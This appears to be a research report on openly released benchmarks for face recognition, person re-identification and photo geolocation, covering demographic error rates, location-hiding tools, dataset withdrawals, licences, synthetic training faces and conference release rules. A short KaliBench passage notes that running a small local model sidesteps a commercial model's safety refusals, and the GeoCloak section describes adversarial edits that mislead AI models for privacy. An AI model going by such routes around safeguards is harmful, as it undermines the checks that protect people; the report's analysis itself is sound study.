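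The test also could not reproduce a contest's effect on a whole field. If Market-1501's creators had run it in 2015, they could have measured what the supermarket images added to the methods of the time. Today's far more accurate software came out of a decade of further research, some of it by people who chose the problem because the dataset was available. Only the forecasters in the fifth step would have had any chance of anticipating that progress.

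## What would be lost if these benchmarks were closed?

Closing a benchmark would keep it from surveillance companies, but also from people who use it to expose faulty systems, hide where they took a photo or find somebody who is missing. Defenders of openness add that intelligence agencies and large companies have their own photos, so closure would mostly weaken the people who might check or resist them. Much of this is right, but most of the benefits depend on independent tests and fairly small sets of test photos, which organisers can provide without publishing the millions of labelled photos that are most useful for training.

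### Errors that vendors do not report

A company that sells face recognition has little reason to disclose which people its software gets wrong. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photo, using pictures they had collected of members of parliament. The programs failed most often on darker-skinned women. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, this work prompted NIST to measure how face recognition errors differ between groups.

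For its first report on demographic differences in face recognition, in December 2019, NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. In many of the algorithms, but not all, groups differed much more in false positives than in false negatives. The two errors tend to have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* links false negatives to poor photography, such as bad lighting on dark skin. False positives differ between groups even when the photos are good, which can happen if the training data include too few faces from a group.

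The gaps were still large in the NIST test results that Grother (2026) presented in *Face Recognition* in June 2026. At a single fixed threshold, one algorithm falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 when both were born in Poland, and one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. If a search works as a series of separate comparisons, checking a man against 1,000 others from his own country at those rates would produce at least one false match about 4% of the time for Poland and 48% for Ghana. An agency would normally set a stricter threshold for such a search, but that would not necessarily close the gap. In a search test with the threshold set for one false alarm in 500 searches, the false alarm rate was one in 16 for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for East European men.

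The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, interpreted the 2019 data more favourably in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), emphasising that the most accurate identification algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups. Both readings fit the data because algorithms vary so much. A buyer therefore needs an independent test to know how a particular algorithm performs across groups.

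The errors matter outside the laboratory. According to the Federation of American Scientists, US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition in its stores, noting more false positives in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. A fairer algorithm, one that worked equally well on everybody, would spare some people a wrongful arrest, but it could still be dangerous because it would also be better at picking protesters out of a crowd.

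### Tools that hide a photo's location

*GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that edits a photo before its owner posts it. The owner supplies the photo and its true location. A vision-language model lists the clues to that location, marks the area each covers, and scores them from 0 to 1 for how precisely they identify the place. The program prioritises clues with a high score relative to their area in the photo, so a street sign that scores 1.0 and fills 1% of the picture comes before a building that scores 0.9 and fills 30%.

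The program can erase a clue, replace it or add a misleading one. It can also change pixels in ways that people barely notice but that cause AI models to make mistakes. After each edit, it checks that the main objects are still there and that the picture still closely resembles the original. If either check fails, it undoes the edit. Then it tries again to work out where the photo was taken, and normally stops once it gets the country wrong. In one example, it swapped a Moroccan number plate for a French one and a Moroccan sofa for a European one, and the model's guess moved from Rabat to Oran, in Algeria.

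*VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) uses a similar cycle but gives the photo's owner more control. The owner chooses how much the photo may reveal, for example the region but not the city, and accepts or rejects each edit.

The table shows how often AI models located the photos before and after editing. The GeoCloak figures are averages over 11 combinations of model and method, on photos without prominent famous landmarks. The VeilLens figures are for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 500 dashcam images from European cities.

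| Tool and measure | Original photos | Edited photos | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCloak, right city | 41.2% | 9.9% | 19.7% (GeoShield) |
| VeilLens, within 0.5 km | 40.2% | 14.6% | 17.4% (GPT-Image-2) |
| VeilLens, within 10 km | 74.4% | 36.4% | 38.2% (GPT-Image-2) |
| VeilLens, within 100 km | 87.2% | 52.8% | 50.4% (GPT-Image-2) |

GPT-Image-2, a general image editor, was given only an instruction to hide the location. It did almost as well as VeilLens, and slightly better at 100 km, but it altered nearly every pixel, while VeilLens altered about 20%.

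An attacker who suspects editing can recover some of the lost accuracy. When Wu and colleagues warned five models that a photo might contain false clues, the models placed 15.9% of edited photos in the right city, up from 11.1% without the warning. GeoCloak takes a median of 8.3 minutes and $0.32 per photo. Its main version requires owners to send an AI company the photo and the true location they want to keep private. A version built on open models avoids this and protects almost as well.

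Both groups needed photos with known locations to test their tools, and GeoCloak's test photos came from public benchmarks, including IM2GPS3k. This is good evidence that protective research uses the same data as geolocation research, though it used very little of that data. Wu and colleagues assembled 1,779 photos and Jin and colleagues used 700 for location, while PIGEOTTO trained on more than four million. Most of the VeilLens photos came from Cityscapes, a dataset made to help computers interpret street scenes, so closing the location benchmarks would not have stopped that work. GeoCloak's developers also needed realistic attackers, and used the openly released GeoVista agent as one of them.

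### Rescuers, investigators and journalists

The clearest benefit to rescuers came from xView2, the open contest on building damage whose results helped United Nations teams in Turkey. For the other uses, the evidence mostly shows that people want the capability. INTERPOL, for example, worked with PIGEON's developers. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on British police software, face search can help identify missing or deceased people when other methods are unsuitable.

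Independent tests show where a face recognition search for a missing person is likely to fail. Grother reports that a Clearview AI algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the photo on file dated from their early teens and the new photo was taken ten years later. Police looking for someone who disappeared at 13 should know these miss rates. Some protective uses depend on data that nobody could publish. NIST (2019), for example, tested face verification on a database of child exploitation images.

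Journalists were locating photos by hand long before software could. Bellingcat, an investigative group, traced the missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 partly by working out where people had photographed it. Automatic geolocation mainly saves such investigators time, and general AI models would still save them much of that time if the benchmarks were closed. Openness helps journalists more directly when they are investigating the dataset itself. Reporters could hardly have traced the children pictured in MegaFace if the dataset had been closed.

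### When publication helps defenders

In computer security, publishing a weakness often helps defenders more than attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw warns the software's maker and waits before publishing. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. A University of Washington team used similar reasoning when it released Grover, a model that generated fake news, to help others build defences against such text.

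Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether this reasoning carries over to AI research. In their framework, publication is more likely to favour defenders when:

- attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, or cannot put it to use
- defenders would not have had it otherwise, and can put it to use
- publication leads more people to work on a defence
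- an effective defence is possible
- the defence can spread without great cost or difficulty

The attackers who gain most from published research are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to have discovered it. GeoSpy's founder, who says he built his tool after reading a paper, seems to fit. What researchers release also affects who benefits. An original insight helps strong engineers, code helps weaker ones, and trained weights help people who can't afford the training.

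Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. Their argument exposes a weakness in measuring uplift one dataset at a time. Each measurement assumes that the other public datasets are available as substitutes, so ten similar face datasets could each show almost no uplift even if together they provide a great deal.

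They tentatively conclude that publication would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so publication could still be worthwhile overall even in those cases.

### Faces and places are hard to patch

Face recognition fails the conditions about defence most clearly. People can't replace their faces as they would a stolen password, and anyone can find photos of them on social media or a conference website. Turning away from the camera protects them less than it once did. When Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people, algorithms in 2026 could find it using a full profile view of him. This result covers only one person, but it is consistent with the large gains on profile views in NIST's other tests.

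Locations are somewhat easier to protect, since GeoCloak and VeilLens do work, but they work only on photos that their owners have not yet shared. An attacker can save an old photo and try again whenever a better model comes out. Each owner also has to know about the risk and edit every photo, whereas a software company can update millions of computers at once. A social media platform could apply the edits centrally, but rewriting the street signs in everybody's photos would be intrusive and would make the photos much less reliable as evidence for investigators.

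Legal limits on police searches could protect everyone without anyone having to alter their face or their photos. Publication may build support for such limits by showing what the technology can do. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that raising the alarm adds little when the danger is already obvious, as it now is with face recognition. Raising the alarm may still be worthwhile for tools that infer locations from photos. The 25 people in Jin and colleagues' user study rated their surprise at what ordinary photos revealed at an average of 4.75 out of 7.

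Errors in face recognition can be fixed by changing the software. A police force can replace an algorithm that misidentifies Black women, even though the women can do nothing about it themselves. The case for publishing test results that reveal such errors is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing data that make a system more accurate at following people.

### Who would keep the capability

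Closing the public face datasets would make little difference to organisations with large collections of their own, but universities, small companies and independent critics would lose much more. British police can search about 19 million photos of people in custody, according to the Home Office, and Google and NtechLab trained their models on millions of private photos in 2015. IARPA also plans to keep its next location benchmark private.

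This is a good argument against expecting closure to restrain powerful states, but a weaker one against closing a dataset to slow the spread of capabilities. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers, because many others have less talent and computing power. Closure might hold back small vendors such as 3DiVi, which seems to have gained from free training photos.

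The capability might be easier to regulate if fewer organisations had it, provided outsiders could still see what those organisations were doing. Openness also helps outsiders do this. The studies that traced computer vision research into surveillance patents relied on published papers, and the list of agencies interested in MegaFace exists because a public university kept records of requests.

### Auditing without public training data

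Those who favour closure can reply that auditing a system does not require public training data. NIST produced all its demographic figures above with test photos it keeps private. *Gender Shades* did not need the vendors' training data either.

A private audit can be more relevant than a public benchmark because it can test the version in use. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the Cognitec software that police were using to search custody photos, on a dataset from an earlier Metropolitan Police study. The police had a 2020 version, which the company had since updated several times, so results for the latest release would have been a poor guide to its accuracy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the false positive rates as 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was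 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The Home Office says such differences arose in "a limited set of circumstances".

The public had to wait more than a year for these results. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a stricter threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. The figures do not show how many of the lost matches were correct.

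Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the government did not publish it until December 2025. The data protection regulator, which had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police, said it was disappointed that nobody had told it sooner (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)). The private test found the problem, but the police forces that wanted the investigative leads could decide how to respond without public scrutiny.

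The Home Office has bought replacement facial recognition software from IDEMIA. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, over a range of thresholds, the software found every correct match and made no false ones for any demographic group. That could mean the software is excellent, or that the test was too easy to reveal its weaknesses. Outsiders would need access to the test photos, or a harder test of their own, to find out which.

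## What have licences, withdrawals and synthetic data achieved?

Microsoft and Duke University each withdrew a widely used dataset in 2019, after an investigation found that surveillance companies and military researchers had used them. The withdrawals ended official distribution, but researchers were still using edited versions of Microsoft's photos in late 2026. Licences that barred commercial use did little better, because most people who shared models trained on those photos left the restriction out. Training on computer-generated faces is a more promising way to protect the people in the photos, but it doesn't limit what face recognition can do, since it is meant to make the technology work just as well without their photos.

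### The 2019 withdrawals

Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to help researchers build systems that recognise celebrities. It contained about 10 million photos of nearly 100,000 people, collected from the web without asking them. Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace investigated who was in the dataset and who had used it. *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) reports that a search of the people's biographies for "journalist" found 69,219 photos of 798 people. Those counted as celebrities also included critics of surveillance, such as the filmmaker Laura Poitras (104 photos) and the security expert Bruce Schneier (107).

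Microsoft also distributed a list of a million names, about 900,000 of them without photos, so that others could collect more photos. Researchers at a joint laboratory of SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong searched for the names and gathered about 7 million photos of another 285,000 people.

The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, a syndicated Financial Times report, names IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii among the companies that had used the deleted dataset, according to citations in research papers. SenseTime and Megvii supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where the authorities were tracking and interning Uyghurs. The papers show that both companies used the photos in research, but not that they used them to develop the equipment.

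A team at Duke University created DukeMTMC by recording students walking between classes on a single day in March 2014. Eight cameras filmed for 85 minutes each, producing more than 2 million frames of about 2,000 people. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation paid for the study. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reports that Harvey and LaPlace verified 143 research citations from China, 47.8% of the world total, and 57 from the United States. Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision, CloudWalk and two Chinese military academies had all tested person re-identification on the dataset or an extension of it.

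The Financial Times published the findings in April 2019. Duke's ethics board then investigated and found that the researchers had broken the terms of its approval. The board had agreed to filming in a defined indoor space and to sharing the data only on request, but the team had filmed outdoors and put everything on a public website. Duke took the site down on 25 April. Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised in a letter published in The Duke Chronicle, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). He wrote that posters at the entrances had told people how to have their data erased, and that nobody had asked. He added that he had never worked on face recognition and had no interest in identifying anyone. That may well be true, but the benchmark scored software on how well it kept track of who was who, and the team's paper had named "sports, security, or surveillance" as applications.

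Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M at about the same time, though accounts of the date range from April to June. It told the Financial Times that it did so "because the research challenge is over". *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that the field has no standard process for withdrawing a dataset. Of six prominent withdrawals, it lists three that came without a reason, including those of MS-Celeb-1M and Duke's dataset. Duke did give an explanation, but in its student newspaper, where a researcher in another country looking for the data was unlikely to see it. The creators of Tiny Images, a general image dataset with offensive labels, were much clearer when they withdrew it, asking everyone to stop using it and delete their copies.

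### What researchers did next

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined 946 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, the older Labeled Faces in the Wild, or a derivative of one of them. They found about 1,400 papers for each of the two withdrawn datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, and read a 20% sample. The table shows how papers published in 2020 used the data.

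| Uses in the sample, 2020 | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Derivative datasets | 17 | 72 |
| Pretrained models | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 73 |

If the samples are representative, the full totals were about 270 and 365. A derivative dataset is one made by cropping, relabelling, cleaning or extending an earlier one. DukeMTMC-ReID, for example, consists of images of individual people cropped from the Duke video, apparently by a fully automatic process. It accounted for 63 of the 73 uses and was still available for download, so hardly anybody still needed the website that Duke had closed.

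The withdrawals may still have had an effect despite these numbers. Some of the 2020 papers must have been under way before April 2019, and nobody knows how many there would have been if both datasets had stayed online. Peng and colleagues also found Reddit posts from people looking for copies, including a student who was "stuck" on a thesis about re-identification without DukeMTMC. Companies that had already downloaded the files didn't need to look for copies, so the withdrawals probably hindered newcomers more than the surveillance companies that had prompted them.

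Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets, including six types of pretrained model. By their count, 21 made a new application possible. One added masks to the photos in Labeled Faces in the Wild so that software could learn to recognise people with covered faces. Seven added labels such as gender, race or "attractiveness". Others only removed errors or lined up the faces, which raises fewer ethical questions but makes the data more useful for training.

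### Why the licences had little effect

Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited passing on the data or anything derived from it. Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories on GitHub that offered models trained on the dataset. Only three kept the non-commercial restriction, while nine had licences that allow commercial use and nine had no licence. Derivative datasets kept the restriction more often. Four of the seven made from MS-Celeb-1M did so, as did all four that the researchers checked for DukeMTMC.

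Lawyers have not settled whether a licence on photos covers a model trained on them. A representative of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, passed on legal advice that such a model "may be considered derivative enough to be ok for commercial use". On that view, a company barred by the licence from training on the photos could instead download a model that someone else had trained on them.

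*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (Chen, Yoshida and Takada, 2023) found similar confusion across image software more generally. It checked 70 popular GitHub projects that stated both their own licence and the datasets they used. All 70 licences allowed commercial use, but 31 projects relied on data that did not. Only 10 were clearly compatible, and the data terms for the other 29 were too vague to tell. These conflicts don't mean that anyone sold a product unlawfully, but a business reading the project's licence would have had no warning of them.

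A ban on commercial use also does little to restrict governments, the users who matter most for surveillance. DukeMTMC's licence had such a ban, but Peng and colleagues point out that government use is not "commercial". A police force could have developed tracking software from the videos without breaking that condition.

### How Labeled Faces in the Wild became a sales tool

Labeled Faces in the Wild never had a licence. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts released it in 2007 to test whether software could tell if two news photos showed the same person. In 2010 the best system was right 84.5% of the time, which was not accurate enough for most products, but the best score has since risen to 99.9%.

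As scores improved, a larger share of the results came from companies. Peng and colleagues used archived copies of the dataset's website to estimate when each result appeared. Before 2014, 3 of the 38 results came from commercial systems. After 2016, 41 of 49 did. By then academic researchers had less reason to submit, because the test could no longer separate the best methods. The change in proportions therefore probably exaggerates how quickly companies took it up, though the number of commercial results also rose.

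In autumn 2019 the organisers added a notice that nobody should use the dataset to conclude that an algorithm was suitable for any commercial purpose. Peng and colleagues still found four companies advertising their scores, one claiming 99.88% accuracy. The dataset is too small to be much use for training a product, so its main commercial value was as a credential, as the MegaFace ranking was for NtechLab. A non-commercial licence in 2007 might have prevented some of this, but the organisers would have had to foresee a market for software that did not yet work.

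### Use of withdrawn data up to 2026

MS-Celeb-1M returned in a new contest within months of its removal. Organisers from Imperial College London and InsightFace, a face recognition project, ran the contest for an October 2019 workshop at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference, and offered entrants 25 gigabytes of cropped faces from the dataset. According to *Microsoft Celeb*, Huawei put up a $5,000 prize and the Chinese company DeepGlint another $3,000. The organisers also provided models trained on the faces, as *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) describes. That study used the same version of the dataset to test whether software recognises people better when their own photos were in its training data. Microsoft's researchers used MS-Celeb-1M again in a November 2019 paper and released a smaller version of it.

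Later evidence is less complete. In December 2022 Chen and colleagues found only four machine learning projects on GitHub that used MS-Celeb-1M, compared with 21 repositories in the earlier study, and concluded that use was falling. But they searched for the dataset by name, which would miss projects that offer a trained model without naming the dataset. They also found eight projects using MegaFace, which its organisers had withdrawn after the contest ended.

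*Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 real face datasets that researchers had released for training. By mid-2025, the original creators no longer offered 10 of them. MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, was one of the three still available. Borsukiewicz and colleagues argue that synthetic faces should replace such datasets, but they used a model trained on MS1MV2 to run their own tests.

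*How Private is Private?* (2026), a paper from October on removing identities from face images, also uses MS1MV2. It describes the dataset as "research-only" and argues that none of its sources' licences prevents the release of derived file lists. Microsoft's original licence was stricter about derivatives, but Microsoft made it harder to follow by closing the whole site, which removed the licence along with the dataset. Peng and colleagues could find the licence only in an archive.

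Deleting every copy of MS-Celeb-1M would not have removed most of these people from face recognition research. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (November 2026) compared MS1MV3, another cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, with WebFace42M, a newer collection of 42 million photos from the web. It flagged 82,780 of the roughly 93,000 people in MS1MV3 as also being in WebFace42M, so a developer who switched from MS1MV3 to WebFace42M would still be training on most of the same people.

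The US government has also withdrawn face data. NIST stopped distributing the three IARPA Janus benchmarks in 2023 and gives no reason on its website. The last and largest, IJB-C, had 138,000 face images and 11,000 videos. Researchers who already had copies kept testing on them. The organisers of a 2024 contest did so, and *Contamination at the Operating Point* also reports tests on them. The withdrawal probably had little effect on what surveillance companies could do, because the Janus sets were mainly for testing and companies could still send their algorithms to NIST's vendor test.

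### Contests that train on synthetic faces

Some contest organisers have tried to have face recognition systems trained without photos of real people. Typically, a generator creates an invented face, then produces dozens of pictures of it with different lighting, angles and expressions. A recognition system trains on many thousands of these invented people and then has to recognise real ones. The pictures of each face need to vary enough to be realistic, but if they vary too much they stop looking like the same person.

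*SDFR* (Otroshi Shahreza, Ecabert and colleagues, 2024) describes the stricter of the two main contests. Entrants could not train their generators on real photos with identity labels. The first task limited them to a million synthetic images and a particular neural network, while the second allowed any number of synthetic images and any network. The table compares the winners with the organisers' baseline systems. The IJB-C column gives the share of same-person pairs that each system accepted when it wrongly accepted one in 10,000 pairs of different people.

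| Training data | Images | Labeled Faces in the Wild | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M (real) | 5.8 million | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| WebFace-4M (real) | 4 million | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 490,000 | 99.1% | 52.4% |
| First-task winner (synthetic) | 1 million | 98.1% | 68.0% |
| Second-task winner (synthetic) | 1.7 million | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Entry that broke the rules (synthetic) | 1 million | 99.0% | 84.1% |

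On the easier test, the best synthetic entry is only about 1.5 points behind MS-Celeb-1M. On IJB-C, even though it used a larger network than the baselines, it missed about 19% of the matches, compared with 4% for MS-Celeb-1M, a difference that an agency searching poor-quality images would notice.

The last row shows how much "synthetic" accuracy can depend on real photos. That team trained on DCFace, a set of artificial faces made by a generator that had learned from CASIA-WebFace, a collection of labelled photos from the web. The team used the same network as the first-task winner and about as many images, but its system accepted 16 percentage points more of the matching pairs. Another team broke the rules by generating pictures of real celebrities, including Morgan Freeman and Taylor Swift.

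The other contest, FRCSyn, allowed such generators. DeAndres-Tame, Tolosana and colleagues (2024), in *Second FRCSyn-onGoing*, required each team to train its system twice, once on CASIA-WebFace and once on its chosen data. They report the gap between the two as:

gap = (accuracy with real data − accuracy with the chosen data) ÷ accuracy with the chosen data

A negative gap means the chosen data worked better than the real photos. The winning systems' results, averaged over four test sets, were as follows.

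| Allowed training data | Accuracy | Same team, CASIA-WebFace only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500,000 synthetic images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Unlimited synthetic images | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| CASIA-WebFace plus up to 500,000 synthetic images | 95.4% | 93.4% |

The system that tied in the second row learned from an existing recognition model trained on part of WebFace260M, a collection of 260 million photos from the web, so the tie still depended on real photos. CASIA-WebFace is also a weak baseline, because it is more than 10 years old and fairly small. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared results on three common tests and found that the best synthetic dataset gave 97.2% accuracy, against 99.1% for a set of 17 million real photos, which means about three times as many errors.

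Avoiding unconsented photos entirely lowers accuracy further. Microsoft later released DigiFace-1M, a dataset of faces rendered by computer from scans of 511 consenting people. Training on half a million of its images gave an average accuracy of 83.5% on five tests, compared with 94.7% for CASIA-WebFace. Faces from generators trained on web photos give much higher accuracy, but these generators can reproduce the people in those photos. Borsukiewicz and colleagues saw possible signs of this in three datasets, including IDiff-Face, which every team on SDFR's final leaderboard had used.

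The contests have also used withdrawn datasets or data derived from them. One of FRCSyn's test sets, BUPT-BalancedFace, belongs to a family of datasets built from MS-Celeb-1M, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). SDFR's organisers used IJB-B and IJB-C the year after NIST stopped distributing them.

### Two kinds of harm

A face dataset can harm the people in it, who never agreed to have their photos copied around the world, as well as anyone whom a police force or company later tries to recognise using the capability it creates. Cameras in Moscow could pick out protesters whether or not they were in a training set, as long as the system had a photo of each of them to search for.

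Synthetic data addresses the first harm. If the accuracy gap closes, nobody will need to collect millions of strangers' photos to train a good system, which would benefit people like those in MS-Celeb-1M. But the same progress would give a small surveillance vendor free training data with fewer legal risks, since privacy laws such as the European Union's restrict the use of real people's faces. Vendors that already have photos could also improve their systems by adding synthetic images, as the FRCSyn team did with CASIA-WebFace. Employees of Tencent, NetEase, Samsung and China Telecom's AI company took part in that contest. They may have had many other uses in mind, but the methods would also work for surveillance.

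More capable systems also have benefits. In the FRCSyn competition, the American company ID R&D raised its system's accuracy on Asian women from 85.7% to 96.8% by training it on synthetic faces instead of CASIA-WebFace, and the differences between demographic groups shrank. Real photos contributed to this improvement, because the generators that made the synthetic faces had been trained on WebFace42M.

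The Duke recordings show that preventing one of the two harms can do little to prevent the other. If Tomasi's team had kept to its approved plan, it would have filmed indoors and checked who was asking for the data. The students would have had much better protection, and some of the companies and military academies might not have got the videos. But any laboratory that got them could have published a better tracking method, and those same companies could have used it on their own footage.

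## What rules and norms govern the release of benchmarks?

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. It has no equivalent rule for surveillance, and in 2026 it required almost every new dataset in its benchmark track to be public. Privacy law mostly governs how people collect face data, while sanctions mostly affect who may enter a contest or win a prize. These rules give the people in a dataset some protection, but they do little to limit what users can do with the dataset after downloading it. A few benchmarks have stronger controls, such as approving each user or keeping the questions private.

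### The NeurIPS code of ethics

Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, researchers who make a dataset of real people should get those people's explicit consent or explain why they could not. Researchers should also stop using datasets that the creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them, and NeurIPS publishes a list of known cases. Microsoft did not tell researchers to stop using MS-Celeb-1M when it removed the dataset in 2019. Researchers can still easily overlook the rule, even with a list, when they use a cleaned copy of a dataset under a different name.

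The rules on surveillance are looser. Under the NeurIPS code, researchers should consult local law before they collect or analyse bulk surveillance data, and nobody should use surveillance to predict protected categories or endanger anyone's well-being. NeurIPS also "strongly discourages" work that could deny people their right to privacy. A benchmark for following people between cameras could comply with the law, use only footage of people who consented, and still help a police force track protesters. NeurIPS could reject a paper presenting such a benchmark, but the code does not require it to.

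Volunteer reviewers do much of the checking. For the 2026 dataset track, NeurIPS told them to request an ethics review only if a paper seemed to raise an ethical problem that they did not feel able to judge themselves. According to NeurIPS (2023), reviewers flagged 395 papers in the main track that year, including 76 for inappropriate applications or impact, up from 47 the year before. A specialist comments on flagged papers, and the other reviewers may take those comments into account.

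### Public datasets as the default

NeurIPS (2026) requires the creators of a new dataset to make it public by the deadline for the final version of their paper, and may remove the paper if they don't. They can keep a separate test set private, but the public data must be the main contribution. NeurIPS makes an exception for cases such as sensitive medical records, where creators can use gated access, which means releasing data only to users who have been approved or have accepted enforceable terms. The approval process must already exist, be open to a large section of the public, respond quickly and remain in place for many years.

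These conditions make sense for science because they let other researchers check the results and prevent authors from sharing data with friends while refusing critics. They also rule out some controls that earlier organisers used. For example, FERET's organisers approved American researchers case by case, which would probably not meet the conditions today.

NeurIPS is more accepting of restrictions on models. In the checklist that every paper must include, it suggests gated release of models as one way to reduce harm. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology, makes the same suggestion.

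In 2026 the dataset track also began to require a standard, machine-readable description of each dataset's limitations, potential biases and intended use. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) said in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that this would reduce the risk of misuse. The description should help researchers who want to use a dataset properly, but a surveillance vendor can ignore it.

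CVPR also favors openness. If authors present a dataset as one of their contributions, CVPR expects them to release it by the deadline for the final paper. It encourages but does not require them to discuss possible harm to society.

### How authors answer the safeguards question

NeurIPS asks in question 11 of its checklist whether the paper describes "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release" of data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" (the paper poses no such risk) and add a sentence or two of explanation. NeurIPS generally does not treat "No" or "N/A" as grounds for rejection.

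*SenseBench* (Zhong, An and colleagues, 2026) answered "N/A", explaining that the release included only a remote sensing benchmark and code, with no high-risk models or scraped personal data. The benchmark tests whether AI models can notice and describe faults in satellite images, such as blur, noise and cloud. The answer is reasonable because the task does not involve finding people or vehicles. An intelligence agency could use such a model to choose the clearest image of a site. The paper's discussion of broader impacts does not mention this use, but the uplift would probably be small.

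In *KaliBench*, Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can turn a plain request into the exact command for one of 1,642 tools in Kali Linux, an operating system that security testers use and attackers can use too. They describe two precautions, a licence that bars commercial use and documentation with guidelines for responsible use. They also argue that the risk is low because the commands come from public manuals and the benchmark covers single commands, not whole attacks. Anyone can still download the data and code.

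Training on the benchmark also improves models. After Li and colleagues trained a small model on 3,504 of the examples, the share of commands it got exactly right without help rose from 19.7% to 32.2%, close to the 33.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 80 times larger. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 left 1,325 of the 5,000 test requests unanswered, probably in part because of the company's safety restrictions. Somebody who runs the small model on their own computer does not face such restrictions. The improvement would also help defenders, but the "Yes" on the checklist doesn't mean the safeguards would stop an attacker.

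Geolocation researchers also disagree about whether the question applies to them. *GeoLocSFT* (2025), which describes a way to train general AI models to locate photos, answered "NA", claiming that its methods lack the high risks of generative models or sensitive datasets. By contrast, Qian and colleagues named targeted harassment among the risks of their EarthWhere benchmark. Talreja and colleagues acknowledged that GeoRC would threaten privacy if it improved geolocation, but argued that better explanations would also show people which details to hide. They released their explanations and code under licences that allow commercial use.

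*CellularS2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on the security of mobile phone networks, gives the shortest explanation for an "N/A" answer, one sentence saying that the work does not have this risk. The answers depend heavily on what authors consider "high risk". NeurIPS would learn more by asking who can download the data and whether anyone can refuse them access.

### Who may enter a contest

Competition platforms restrict entry more strictly than conferences restrict downloads. A Kaggle contest with $100,000 in prizes, whose rules HeroX reproduces, was closed to residents of Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Sudan, and to anyone subject to US export controls or sanctions. Entrants could use the data only for the competition. The platform DrivenData also excludes people under US sanctions. In one contest, it barred anyone located in Russia from winning a prize, whatever their citizenship.

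Data rules vary by contest. Zindi's *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines* allows commercial use of open contest data but prohibits entrants from sharing private data with anyone outside the contest. This prohibition can keep a dataset from spreading if entrants follow it.

Some government sponsors go further and restrict who can enter. Undark reported that the US government's Passenger Screening Algorithm Challenge, which offered $1.5 million on Kaggle, was legally closed to foreigners. Many of Kaggle's members, who came from at least 194 countries, objected. IARPA opened its 2017 face recognition prizes to foreigners, and the Russian company NtechLab and the Chinese company Yitu won them.

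A check against sanctions lists would probably not have stopped NtechLab in 2017, because the European Union did not sanction it over Moscow's cameras until 2023. Governments usually impose sanctions after they have evidence of harm, and by then a company may already have the credential it wanted.

In March 2026 NeurIPS briefly adopted a much broader restriction. It announced it would refuse papers from any institution under US sanctions, saying its California-based foundation had to comply with US law, Baptista reported for Reuters. The sanctions database NeurIPS used included the surveillance companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Chinese professional bodies called for a boycott and withdrew funding for researchers applying to attend.

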